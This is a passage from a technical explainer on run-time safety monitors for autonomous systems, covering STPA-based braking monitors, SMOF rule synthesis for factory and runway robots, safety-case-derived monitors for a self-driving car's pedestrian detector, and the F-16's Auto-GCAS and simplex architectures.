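Gautham and colleagues divided monitors into three types according to where the causes arise. Data monitors check the readings that enter and leave a controller, network monitors check the messages between components, and functional monitors check whether a controller's behaviour fits its inputs and internal state. They then injected two faults into the simulation.

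The first fault corrupted the status signal. The brake controller applied the brakes, but the speed controller did not receive the correct status and kept the throttle on. The gap to the object ahead fell to 1.9 metres after four seconds. A functional monitor at the brake controller detected the fault because it compared the status signal with the car's actual deceleration. The monitor at the speed controller did not detect it, because it checked that the throttle was released when the status showed braking, and the corrupted status did not show braking. The network monitor did not detect it either, because the wrong signal arrived on time.

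The second fault was the late-braking scenario, produced by a simulated attacker who sent extra messages over the network. The network monitor detected it first. The functional monitor at the brake controller detected it once the time to collision was shorter than the stopping time and the car was not slowing down. This is a good reason to have both, since the network monitor gives more warning and the functional monitor could also catch late braking from causes that nobody has listed.

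The test does not fully support the study's conclusion about accurately detecting where a hazard begins. Gautham and colleagues injected only two faults, both from scenarios for which they had already designed monitors. The test could therefore show that the monitors worked as intended, but not that the analysis had found the right scenarios. Neither fault was in a sensor, so the data monitors had nothing to detect. In the text, Gautham and colleagues describe the detections only as "much earlier", without saying whether there was time to respond, and do not report whether the monitors raised false alarms in ordinary driving.

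STPA-based monitoring has uses beyond braking. Gautham and colleagues cite earlier work on artificial pancreases, and the 2023 survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* cites a system that monitors the autopilot sensors of delivery vehicles.

### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

A monitor's specification must cover how to respond to a problem as well as how to detect it. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to search for suitable responses automatically. The method came from researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a French laboratory in Toulouse, and at Airbus Defence and Space, and it became the Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF).

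SMOF begins with a different hazard analysis, HAZOP-UML. Analysts draw diagrams of the robot's tasks and apply guide words such as "no", "later" and "other than" to each message or condition. For example, if an operator loads a map into the robot, analysts use "other than" to consider whether the operator might load the wrong one. They then turn each hazard that a monitor can address into a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold.

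Machin and colleagues give the example invariant "The robot's speed must not exceed 3 metres a second." They call any state that breaks the invariant catastrophic and assume that the damage is immediate and irreversible, so the monitor has to act earlier, for example by braking at 2 metres a second. Speeds between 2 and 3 metres a second are warning states, and lower speeds are safe states in which the monitor does not intervene.

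A response can change the robot's state, as braking does, or prevent a change, as locking the wheels of a stationary robot does. A model checker tests whether a set of responses is safe, meaning the robot can never reach a catastrophic state, and permissive, meaning the robot can still do its work. Without the permissiveness requirement, the search could return a rule that keeps the brakes on permanently.

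Permissiveness is harder to define than safety because it depends on what the robot is for. SMOF instead uses a general requirement that the robot be able to get from any state it can reach to every state that is not catastrophic. A weaker version requires only that the robot can reach those states from its starting state, so a monitor may stop it at the edge of a forbidden zone and leave it there until a person moves it.

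### A rule for the arm

The factory robot, built by the German company Kuka, has an arm on a moving base and carries boxes of parts near people. Its collision-avoidance sensors measure the distance from the base to an obstacle, so they don't protect anyone from an arm that sticks out past the base. The invariant is that the arm must not extend beyond the base when the robot moves faster than a certain speed.

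Machin and colleagues work this rule out in symbols, so the figures here are invented. Let the speed limit with the arm out be 0.3 metres a second. Suppose the base can accelerate by at most 0.4 metres a second every second, and the monitor and brakes together take up to 0.2 seconds to act. The robot can gain 0.08 metres a second in that time. A margin of 0.1 is enough, which puts the trigger at 0.2 metres a second. Three speed ranges and two arm positions make six states:

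| Speed of the base | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 m/s | Safe, no response | Safe, no response |
| 0.2 to 0.3 m/s | Warning, lock the arm | Warning, brake |
| 0.3 m/s or more | Warning, lock the arm | Catastrophic |

At 0.25 metres a second with the arm folded, the robot can reach the catastrophic state in one step only if it speeds up and extends its arm at the same time. Machin and colleagues consider this highly unlikely, but their safety check still covers it. They ignore such coincidences when they check permissiveness, so a robot that can reach a state only through a coincidence does not count as able to work.

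The search found three acceptable sets of responses. The one in the table was chosen because it has only one state in which the robot cannot remain, the state where it has to brake. The other two sets each have two such states.

The rule works only because the monitor can lock the arm. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, shows that a monitor that can only brake has to keep the robot slow even when the arm is folded, because brakes cannot stop the arm from extending while the robot is moving fast. With the figures above, the robot would start braking at 0.2 metres a second and take at least five minutes to cross a 60-metre hall, compared with one minute at 1 metre a second.

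Even so, Masson questions whether a robot must be able to reach every harmless state. If the factory robot could do its job at low speed, brakes alone would be enough, and the factory would save the cost of a reliable arm lock. Her thesis adds a way for engineers to specify which states the robot's tasks require.

### Hazards with no acceptable rule

Boxes can slide off the robot's base, so the robot has to drive more slowly when it carries them there. The monitor can detect a box and measure the speed, but its only response is to brake. Machin and colleagues' search found no acceptable rule, because in the model a box could appear on the base while the robot was driving fast, and braking would then be too late. The only safe rule was to drive slowly even when the base was empty.

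They solved this by adding a usage assumption that only the robot's own arm may put a box on the base. The gripper must then hold a box before one can appear on the base, so the monitor can observe the gripper and brake in time. With this assumption, the search returned 32 acceptable sets of responses, one of which used only braking.

The monitor now depends on a procedure, and Machin and colleagues acknowledge that workers may break it by loading the base themselves. The remaining danger looks fairly small. If someone puts a box on a stationary robot, the monitor detects it and limits the speed before the robot sets off. The rule fails if someone adds a box while the robot is already driving too fast to carry one safely, which would be odd but is possible in a factory where people work beside it.

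Tilted boxes are a harder problem. The boxes have open tops, so parts may fall out if the arm tilts them too far. At first the monitor could only stop the arm from rotating, and no rule could ensure safety because the gripper could close on a box when the arm was already tilted. Masson describes two solutions. One was to relax the invariant inside the storage area, where the industrial partner said that falling parts were not very dangerous because they would not fall far. The other was to change the design so that the monitor could lock the gripper open whenever the arm was tilted, which made the original invariant achievable.

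A failed search shows, before anyone builds the robot, that the monitor as designed cannot assure the behaviour and still let the robot work. The engineer then has to provide another sensor or response, change the procedure or accept a weaker requirement. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that a failed search often results from the general version of permissiveness, which is very demanding, so the engineer should first check whether the robot needs every state.

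### Dividing hazards between rules, structure and monitors

Masson's other case is a robot that measures the brightness of runway lamps at night. Its developer is the French company Sterela. The hazard analysis examined 1,623 possible deviations and reduced them to ten hazards, which she divides as follows:

| Safeguard | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Operating rule | Runway open to planes; battery charge too low; lamps not checked correctly; operator unavailable; robot falls during loading or unloading |
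| Mechanical structure | Debris left on the runway |
| Monitor | Dangerous speed; runway cannot be cleared; robot enters a forbidden zone; robot hits an obstacle |

The hazard of a runway that cannot be cleared shows how a procedure and a monitor can depend on each other. The original plan for an emergency landing was for the robot to drive itself off the runway, but this required unrealistically high confidence in its navigation, battery, sensors and motors. Masson proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead. The operator works at a distance in the dark and can find the robot only from the position it transmits, so the monitor stops the robot as soon as communication fails to keep it at its last known position.

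The table does not show which behaviours *only* a monitor can assure. Masson assigns the monitor the hazards in which it can intervene, but a different design might remove one of them. For instance, a motor that cannot exceed the speed limit would make a speed monitor unnecessary if the robot never needed to go faster for another task.

The model of the obstacle hazard was also too large for the automatic search. The robot must stop for people but has to pass its sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps. It therefore needs an extra laser to tell tall obstacles from low ones, and a new response that prevents it from turning towards the lamps. A realistic model of the space around the robot had 94 warning states. The full search did not finish in a reasonable time, and a faster version found no rule. Masson wrote the rule by hand and used the model checker to confirm that it was safe and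 permissive.

### How complete is the list of hazards?

The main objection to this approach is that the monitors can only be as complete as the list of hazards. Machin and colleagues check their rules with a model checker but say that the hazard analysis behind them is not formal. Masson adds that nobody has defined a method for turning a hazard into invariants when this can't be done directly, so the result depends on the user's expertise.

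Guide words and fixed prompts probably make omissions less likely, because analysts have to consider each message or order in turn, and 1,623 deviations are far more than anyone would think of unaided. But those deviations all came from 47 messages and 24 conditions in the analysts' diagrams, and an interaction missing from the diagrams would not produce any. The analysts also have to judge each result correctly. In Gautham and colleagues' table, a complete failure to brake is linked to inappropriate speed but not to unsafe distance, although it plainly causes both.

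A better reply is that a monitor close to the harm does not need a separate rule for each cause, as with the drone's battery charge. The arm rule works whether the arm extends because of a programming error, a bad plan or an attacker. The list then has to include every serious harm but not every way of causing one, which makes it much shorter. The drawback is that such a monitor gives less warning, as the network attack on the emergency brake showed. It therefore makes sense to have a monitor close to each serious harm and add earlier ones for causes the analysts know about.

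A rule for a listed hazard can also be based on the wrong top speed, as the delivery robot's was. The runway robot's stopping distance is based on obstacles moving at no more than about 5 kilometres an hour, because an operating rule bans vehicles from the runway and leaves only pedestrians. A deer running at 40 kilometres an hour would cover the warning distance in about an eighth of the time a pedestrian would take at that speed limit. Machin and colleagues also assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect and rely on other engineering work to make them nearly so.

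Mistakes can also enter after the proof. In Masson, Machin and colleagues' slides *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (2016), the code for the arm rule swaps the two responses. As printed, the monitor brakes when the arm is folded and tries to lock the arm when it is already extended, so the robot can speed up with its arm extended. This is probably a copying error, and running the model checker on the final code would catch it.

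More recent projects still need this kind of work around the monitor. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a ground robot for nuclear radiation inspection and uses a model checker to test the design against timed requirements. The robot's monitor converts sensor readings into green, amber and red hazard levels. *Safe-ROS* (2025) reports that a separate safety system can prevent unsafe outcomes even when the robot's own software is unverified. However, its developers verified a property that covers only basic safety behaviour, and they have not formally established that the robot and its safety system are safe together. They say that doing so requires a full safety argument that defines the safe states, the recovery procedures and what happens when something fails. Engineers can also derive the monitors from such an argument.

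## A self-driving car's pedestrian detector: choosing monitors from the safety case

Engineers build a safety case from claims, evidence, context and assumptions. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car detects pedestrians well enough". Evidence, such as a test report, supports a claim. Context specifies which car, roads and weather the claim covers. An assumption is something the engineers take to be true, for instance that the camera keeps pointing where the factory aimed it. The engineers break each large claim into smaller ones, forming a tree, until they have evidence for every claim at the bottom.

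All of this describes the car before it goes into service. Afterwards, roads change, cameras drift and software is updated, so a sound safety argument can become unsound even if nobody changes it. *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, recommends monitoring any assumption or context that must hold for safety and may stop holding in use. Its example is a visual sensor that needs a minimum level of light.

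In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) turn this advice into a method. They start from the argument that the system is safe and look for events in operation that could defeat that argument, whereas STPA analysts start from a harm and look for the orders that could cause it.

### Challenging each part of the argument

Their example is part of a simplified safety case for a car on public roads. Software trained by machine learning detects objects around the car and has to meet a safety requirement called SR1. They don't give its wording, so suppose that SR1 allows the detector to miss three pedestrians in every 1,000 miles and that it missed two per 1,000 miles in tests. (Both figures are invented. A miss is a failure of one component, and other sensors may still see the pedestrian.)

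The claim that the detector meets SR1 rests partly on testing. The detector passed its tests, the tests covered the operating context, and the test vehicle was similar enough to the cars on the road. The claim also rests on how the engineers developed the detector. The learned model meets its own requirements, the design decisions were appropriate, the process was rigorous enough, and a design review found no hazardous errors.

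For each part of this argument, an engineer writes a challenge claim, which would undermine that part if true, and names the counter-evidence that would support the challenge. For example, the claim about the test vehicle may fail if somebody has since fitted the cars with a different camera, and the counter-evidence would be a vehicle change report. Every challenge is hypothetical before the cars go into service, so the engineer decides what to monitor to detect the counter-evidence, what criterion to judge it by, and what the trigger should be.

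For the detector and related parts of the safety case, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy arrive at nine monitors:

| Counter-evidence | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Detection performance | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | Rate more than 10% above the test results |
| Observed operating context | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the test distribution |
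| Vehicle change reports | Physical changes that may affect the software | Notice of a modification |
| Software bug reports | Errors in object detection found in use | Notice of an error |
| Incident reports | Incidents related to object detection | Notice of an incident that may be hazardous |
| Camera maintenance records | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| Camera drift measurements | Rate of drift | Faster than the design assumed |
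| Software update | Version of the object detection software | Unapproved version running |
| Lidar (laser sensor) status | Whether the lidar is available | No output to the detector |

Four of the nine rely on reports or records. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count these as run-time monitors because their definition covers any mechanism, even a purely procedural one, that reveals the information during operation. This is reasonable, but such a monitor depends on people keeping accurate records. If a garage replaces a camera and doesn't report it, the monitor fails without anyone noticing.

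The two camera monitors show why one assumption may need more than one check. Time since calibration is easy to record, but it's only a proxy for accuracy. If someone knocks a camera out of line the day after calibration, it will still pass the check until the six months are up. Measuring drift is more direct, but it requires a way to compare the camera's view with a reference.

The image monitor compares camera images from use with those from the tests. A car can be inside its operating context but outside the test distribution. For instance, the context may permit driving at dusk on wet roads, although the tests contained hardly any images of a low sun reflected in a wet road. Checking light levels and road surfaces separately would not reveal this gap if the tests included plenty of images of low sun and plenty of wet roads, but few that combined them. Even a correct trigger shows only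 that the tests provide little evidence about the detector's performance on such images, and the detector may still handle them well.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do not ask whether a monitor is the best safeguard in each case. The four questions from the drone example suggest that it often isn't. A car can be designed not to run unapproved software. A service schedule can deal with calibration, provided that the car won't drive itself when a service is overdue. But detection performance and the observed context depend on streets and people that the engineers have not yet encountered, so work before deployment can't settle them for good. They are therefore the strongest candidates for behaviour that only monitoring can assure.

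### From a trigger to a narrower claim

Suppose the fleet misses 2.4 pedestrians per 1,000 miles, 20% more than in the tests, over enough miles to rule out chance. Someone must then carry out an impact assessment, which traces the consequences through the safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list several possibilities for this trigger. The test and design evidence may be flawed, or the cars may be driving in an environment the engineers did not expect. The risk of hitting a pedestrian may be higher than they thought. The trigger may also be badly chosen, making this a false alarm. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only the cars in one region.

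The engineers then either rebut the counter-evidence or act on it. They might argue that the misses occurred in conditions that are unlikely to recur, or that other sensors are making up for the shortfall and the risk is still well within tolerable limits. They should record any rebuttal. If they have none, they must restrict the cars' use, for example by lowering their speed, keeping them out of a particular environment or, in an extreme case, taking the whole fleet off the road.

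Suppose the extra misses come from one district where roadworks have changed the street lighting. The operator keeps the cars out of that district after dark, and the engineers add this restriction to the safety case, narrowing its top-level claim. Monitoring continues while they retrain the detector on images from the district and test it again. The retrained software is an unapproved version until they renew the argument for it, and its test results set a new baseline for the count of missed pedestrians. They can then update the safety case a second time and lift the restriction.

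At 2.4 misses, the detector still meets SR1, which allows three. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose a 10% rise as the trigger because the test results comfortably exceeded the requirement, and they intended it to give warning while the detector still met that requirement. But they also describe the triggers as thresholds beyond which the safety case can be considered no longer valid, which is too strong here. A rate of 2.4 contradicts the claim that the tests predict performance on the road, but the detector still meets SR1, with less margin than before.

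Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect collecting this information to involve fleet owners, independent garages, manufacturers and private owners, possibly in several countries with different rules. The fleet-wide count will be wrong if any of these contributors stops providing data.

### How many miles it takes to see a 10% rise

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy explain why they chose 10%, but not how far the fleet must drive before a 10% rise can be distinguished from chance. The illustrative calculation below uses an invented rate of two misses per 1,000 miles.

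If someone applied the trigger to each 1,000 miles separately, three misses would be enough to set it off. If misses occur independently, an unchanged detector would have three or more in 32% of these stretches by chance, and a detector whose true miss rate had risen by 10% would do so in 38%. The trigger would go off often in both cases, so it would reveal almost nothing about whether the detector had changed.

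Longer distances help because random variation grows only with the square root of the expected count. Let N be the number of misses expected at the old rate. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the alarm has to be set at about N + 1.645√N. To detect a true 10% rise 80% of the time, the new average of 1.1N has to lie 0.84 standard deviations above the alarm:

1.1N − 0.84√(1.1N) = N + 1.645√N

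The solution is about 640 expected misses, which takes 320,000 miles at two misses per 1,000 miles. The alarm goes off at 682 misses. If it were set at 704, exactly 10% above the expected number, it would fail to go off about half the time when the miss rate had truly risen by 10%.

Larger rises are much easier to detect:

| True rise in the rate | Misses expected at the old rate | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day |
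|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 640 | 320,000 | 32 days |
| 50% | About 30 | 15,000 | A day and a half |
| 100% | About 10 | 5,000 | Half a day |

A pilot fleet of ten cars would need most of a year to detect the 10% rise. By then, it would have missed about 64 more pedestrians than the tests predicted. A 10% threshold therefore suits a large fleet and a slow deterioration. A small fleet needs a higher threshold, and its operator has to accept that smaller changes will go unnoticed.

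Real fleets need more miles than the table shows. The test rate is also an estimate, and if it is based on about as many miles as the fleet's rate, the tests and the fleet each need roughly twice the miles listed. Misses also cluster, since one badly lit crossing can produce several in an evening. If an engineer repeats the 5% test every day, the chance of at least one false alarm rises far above 5%, unless the test allows for repeated checks.

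The number of misses per mile also depends on how many pedestrians the cars encounter. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the cars encounter 2,000 pedestrians in 1,000 miles. If the operator moves the fleet to a city centre where they encounter 3,000 over the same distance, the rate per mile rises by 50% although the detector is no worse. A move to quieter roads could likewise hide a real deterioration. Misses per pedestrian would be a better criterion, but then the operator has to know how many pedestrians there were, including those the detector missed.

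### Pedestrians that nothing saw

A detector can't report a pedestrian it has missed. Another source has to reveal the miss, perhaps a separate sensor, a person reviewing the recording or, at worst, a collision report. The fleet's count of misses therefore includes only those that another source revealed. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example, the lidar feeds the detector, so the lidar isn't a fully independent source.

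This gap can make a worsening detector look better. Suppose the cars carry a separate thermal camera to check the detector. In dry weather the detector misses two pedestrians per 1,000 miles and the camera detects 90% of them, so the fleet records 1.8 misses, and neither system detects the other 0.2 pedestrians. In heavy rain the detector misses four pedestrians over the same distance and the camera detects only 40% of them. Recorded misses fall by 11%, to 1.6, while the number of pedestrians that neither system detects rises twelvefold, to 2.4.

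Adding sensors helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), consider five sensors that each find 90% of objects. If their errors are independent, a majority vote finds 99.1%. But all five could miss an object that never appeared in the training data, so Bloomfield and colleagues call for evidence about possible shared causes of failure.

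The gap in the fleet count also weakens the rebuttal that other sensors are compensating for the detector. The count will tend to support this rebuttal even when it is wrong, because it leaves out most pedestrians that no sensor saw. A fairer check would be to have people label a random sample of recordings without seeing what any of the sensors reported. This is slow and expensive, and the reviewers may also miss people in poor visibility.

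### Indicators attached to claims

Fleet triggers of this kind have a place in the standard UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), each of which compares a metric with a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the claim is false if the metric crosses the threshold, but can also be false when it doesn't.

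The count of missed pedestrians could serve as an SPI, as long as the engineers match each threshold to the right claim. With the figures above, the threshold is 2.2 misses for the claim that the tests predict performance on the road, and three for the claim that the detector meets SR1.

UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which record events such as collisions after they happen, from leading indicators, which give earlier warning, such as a fail-safe activating unexpectedly. Lagging indicators alone don't satisfy the standard. It gives many examples of indicators, but Ratiu and colleagues observe that the reasoning for how a given indicator contributes to safety often remains implicit. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method supplies some of that reasoning because it links each monitor to the challenge that led to it.

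Ratiu and colleagues also apply the method to the indicators themselves. They write down the argument that a set of SPIs keeps a safety case valid, then challenge its claims, for example by asking whether any set of indicators can cover an open world or whether the leading ones give people enough time to respond. They propose monitoring the monitors with "meta-SPIs". One detects a loss that no lower-level indicator warned of, such as a collision with a pedestrian when none of the detector's monitors had raised an alert. Another detects that new violations of an indicator are arriving before anyone has finished analysing the old ones, and a third detects that a response has failed to stop the violations. These checks are useful, but the first can reveal a gap in the indicators only after a loss has occurred.

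Another complaint about run-time monitors is that they typically report only whether a constraint holds. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that this leaves the probability of failure unknown, and addresses the problem with a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep a running measure of confidence in a claim, and tries it on a simulated car that detects traffic cones.

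In tests, Herd and colleagues' detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. They express this as a belief of 0.956 that the claim about its performance holds, a disbelief of 0.043 and a tiny remainder of uncertainty. They then add more uncertainty because the test data may be imperfect. During the simulated drive, the monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames without a violation raise the belief a little, while any violation lowers it at once. They deliberately depart from standard Bayesian updating so that a violation prompts quick action.

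The result depends heavily on the threshold. If three cones are in view and the detector misses one in every frame, no frame counts as a violation. The belief in the detector's performance therefore goes up, even though it is missing a third of the cones, compared with 4% in the tests. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. The experiment avoids the problem of uncounted misses because the simulator knows where every cone is.

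Neither of these later works tests whether Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method leads engineers to the right monitors. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrated it only on their own simplified example. They planned case studies by independent engineers, applications to other kinds of autonomous system, and observation of the resulting monitors in operation. Without such results, the best argument for the method is that a reviewer can go through the safety case and see which claims have no monitor. But if the safety case omits a hazard, there is no claim about it to challenge, so the method misses it, just as a hazard analysis with an incomplete list would.

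### Monitoring inside the car

A fleet count may make the cars safer next month, but only an on-board monitor can help a pedestrian whom the detector is missing now. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template for such a monitor, with three kinds of "guard" around a machine-learning sensor. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the sensor performs poorly, a health guard checks for signs of trouble inside the model, and a behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against known limits. A guard can trigger a recovery, such as correcting the car's course, slowing down, or halting.

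One possible environment guard is a model trained to give a confidence value with each answer. Low confidence can indicate that the car is in an unfamiliar situation. But the value isn't a probability, so engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and do so again whenever the model changes.

A health guard can make small changes to the most influential parts of an image and check whether the model's answer stays the same. If the answer changes easily, it is unreliable. But a stable answer may still be wrong, because the model could label an unfamiliar object as a road sign in every version of the image. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advise against using this check without other guards.

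They keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because a guard needs stronger assurance than the sensor it protects. They also list ways the monitor itself could fail. A guard that intervenes too readily can make the wider system unsafe, for instance by braking hard in fast traffic for no reason. The sensor and guard may share a cause of failure, or the car may leave its permitted conditions in a way that no guard can detect.

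*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) devotes a stage of its process to systems leaving their operating context. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a stage is necessary because it is unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within its intended context. A flash flood, for example, can put a car outside its context before the car can avoid it. The July 2026 edition of SACE mainly revises the guidance on verification, so its advice on leaving the operating context has probably changed little since the first edition in 2022.

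Under SACE, engineers must show that the car detects when it is leaving its operating context, that it has a strategy for staying safe outside that context, and that the transition itself is safe. The car may rely on a proxy to detect the boundary. In one example, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain, which it estimates from the sensor that controls the windscreen wipers. The wipers switch to rapid mode below that limit, so the car can treat rapid wiping as the boundary. This gives an early warning but also causes some false alarms in rain that the car could have handled.

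If the rain hovers around the threshold, the car could switch in and out of autonomous driving every few seconds. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that once the system is outside the boundary, it should continue to treat itself as outside for a minimum time. They also ask engineers to check what happens if the car detects a boundary crossing too early, too late, by mistake or not at all, both when leaving and when returning.

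SACE covers only work done before deployment and leaves managing safety in operation to other processes, so the fleet monitors complement it. Engineers can use SACE to prepare the car for rain beyond its limit, and a count of missed pedestrians could later show that they set the limit too high.

When the car is outside its operating context, it needs what Hawkins and colleagues call a minimum risk strategy. The simplest is to return to that context. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car in a rainstorm can't change the weather. The car could hand control to a person, if one is on board, but Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver may need around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over. At 15 metres a second, the car travels about 525 metres in that time, so it has to be able to slow down or stop safely without waiting for the driver.

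## Automatic ground collision avoidance: when a monitor takes over the controls

A fighter pilot who has passed out in a dive can't respond to a warning, so many F-16 fighters carry a monitor that can fly the aircraft itself. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and returns control to the pilot. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, ground collisions account for roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths.

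This monitor guards against a pilot's error or incapacity rather than the mistakes of an autonomous function. The causes AFRL lists are loss of consciousness under high acceleration, spatial disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and overload. Disorientation is hard to correct from the cockpit because, according to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022), the inner ear can signal motion that isn't happening or miss motion that is. Procedures don't solve the problem because a pilot in any of these conditions may be unable to follow them.

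### Predicting the escape

Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, break ground collision avoidance into stages. Skoog led NASA's work on the subject, and Hook is a professor at the University of Tulsa. With details from AFRL, the sequence for Auto-GCAS is roughly this:

1. Measure the aircraft's position and motion, using GPS for position.
2. Predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began its escape now, given how sharply it can manoeuvre and how far the prediction could be wrong.
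3. Scan a stored digital map of the terrain around the aircraft's present and predicted positions.
4. Compare the escape path with the terrain to find how close they come and how much time is left.
5. At the last instant, take control and fly the escape.
6. Return control once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain.

The comparison in step 4 uses the escape path because the present path would be a poor guide to danger. A pilot diving at a target is on course to hit the ground for most of the dive, which is acceptable as long as a pull-up would still clear the ground.

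Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. During the escape, it loses 100 metres in the second it takes to level the wings, then another 134 metres as it pulls up along an arc with a radius of 1,000 metres. With a buffer of 50 metres, the system can wait until the aircraft is 284 metres above the ground before it starts the escape. It would not intervene if the pilot pulled out at 400 metres.

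If the safeguard is only a warning and the pilot needs three seconds to react, the warning has to sound at 584 metres. It will then be a false alarm on every dive that the pilot intends to end at 400 metres. Automatic recovery removes the pilot's decision from the timing condition, so it can trigger later, with fewer false alarms. The Mobility Forum describes a prompt to the pilot before the system takes over, but the recovery doesn't depend on an answer.

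The system has to intervene late so that it prevents collisions without preventing low flying. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which uses ground collision avoidance as an example, describes the system's purpose as supporting flight at low altitude over terrain. A system that pulled up whenever the ground was near would defeat that purpose, and pilots would have good reason to switch it off. Pilots can override automatic ground collision avoidance, according to Defence Blog.

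The published test results are better evidence about recovery than about false alarms. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate would probably be below 0.2%. But the flights averaged about 16 pull-ups each, so the testers must have been provoking them deliberately. The figures therefore can't show how often the system would interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose.

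### Twelve aircraft saved, and one it could not help

The system has saved 12 F-16s since 2014, according to the latest official count, in FAASTeam's *1 Sec to Live* (2025), a notice from the US aviation regulator's safety team. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division also said it had saved 12 aircraft, along with at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). One of the aircraft presumably had two people on board.

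The count of F-16s saved was already 12 in April 2022, when The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) also reported three F-22s saved. Either no F-16 has needed saving since then, or later saves haven't been added to the published count.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the much-quoted figure that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. Skoog gave the same percentage on a Pentagon web radio programme years before the system entered service, and the National Guard reported his explanation that his team had based its tests on past fighter accidents. The figure is therefore best read as a prediction from testing, not a success rate measured in service. The saves are still strong evidence that the system works. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US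 Navy is about to fit it to two more types of jet.

Kevin Price, an AFRL expert, has said that Auto-GCAS "essentially solved" ground collisions for the American F-16s that carry it. A crash in South Korea in May 2023 is an exception. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) summarises the Air Force's investigation. An F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in rain and thick cloud and lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds later. In less than 30 seconds, the navigation system, Auto-GCAS and the horizon lines on the head-up display had all begun to fail. The pilot realised that the main horizon display was wrong, then found that the backup was wrong too. He ejected at 710 feet, less than three minutes after take-off, and the aircraft was destroyed.

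A single electrical fault had disoriented the pilot and disabled the monitor designed to protect pilots in that state. The pilot or the monitor might have compensated for the loss of the other, but both depended on the same power supply.

The loss of a Taiwanese F-16V on 6 January 2026 raises the same problem. The aircraft lacked Auto-GCAS because its older analogue flight controls make the system difficult to install. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had described a mission computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. Auto-GCAS might not have saved him even if it had been installed. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, points out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system takes its data from the mission computer and can't work if that computer fails.

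A month earlier, another Taiwanese pilot had lost consciousness, and his aircraft had fallen from 20,000 feet to 6,000. NOWnews reports that he woke after repeated radio calls from the pilot flying beside him and recovered. The other pilot was acting as the monitor, and the calls worked only because the aircraft was high enough to allow time for several.

### From protecting a pilot to limiting software

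Auto-GCAS can act without information about why the pilot is flying into the ground, so it would work just as well if the pilot were software. Engineers now use this arrangement, called run-time assurance, for functions they can't prove safe.

The idea is older than the F-16 system. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to the "simplex architecture" that Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan proposed for control systems in 1998 and Lui Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. In a simplex design, a simple controller backed by strong evidence protects a complex one that performs better. Sha called this using simplicity to control complexity. Engineers don't have to prove the complex controller if they can prove the simple one and the switching mechanism.

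NASA arrived at the same arrangement through its work on ground collision avoidance. After completing its research on fighters in 2011, it restructured the software to suit other aircraft, including small drones. From 2015 to 2017, Skoog's project combined ground collision avoidance on a drone with route following, airspace boundaries and emergency landing. Each of these could require a different manoeuvre, so the engineers had to design a way to coordinate the monitors. Hook and Skoog preferred several simple monitors to one complex one because simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify.

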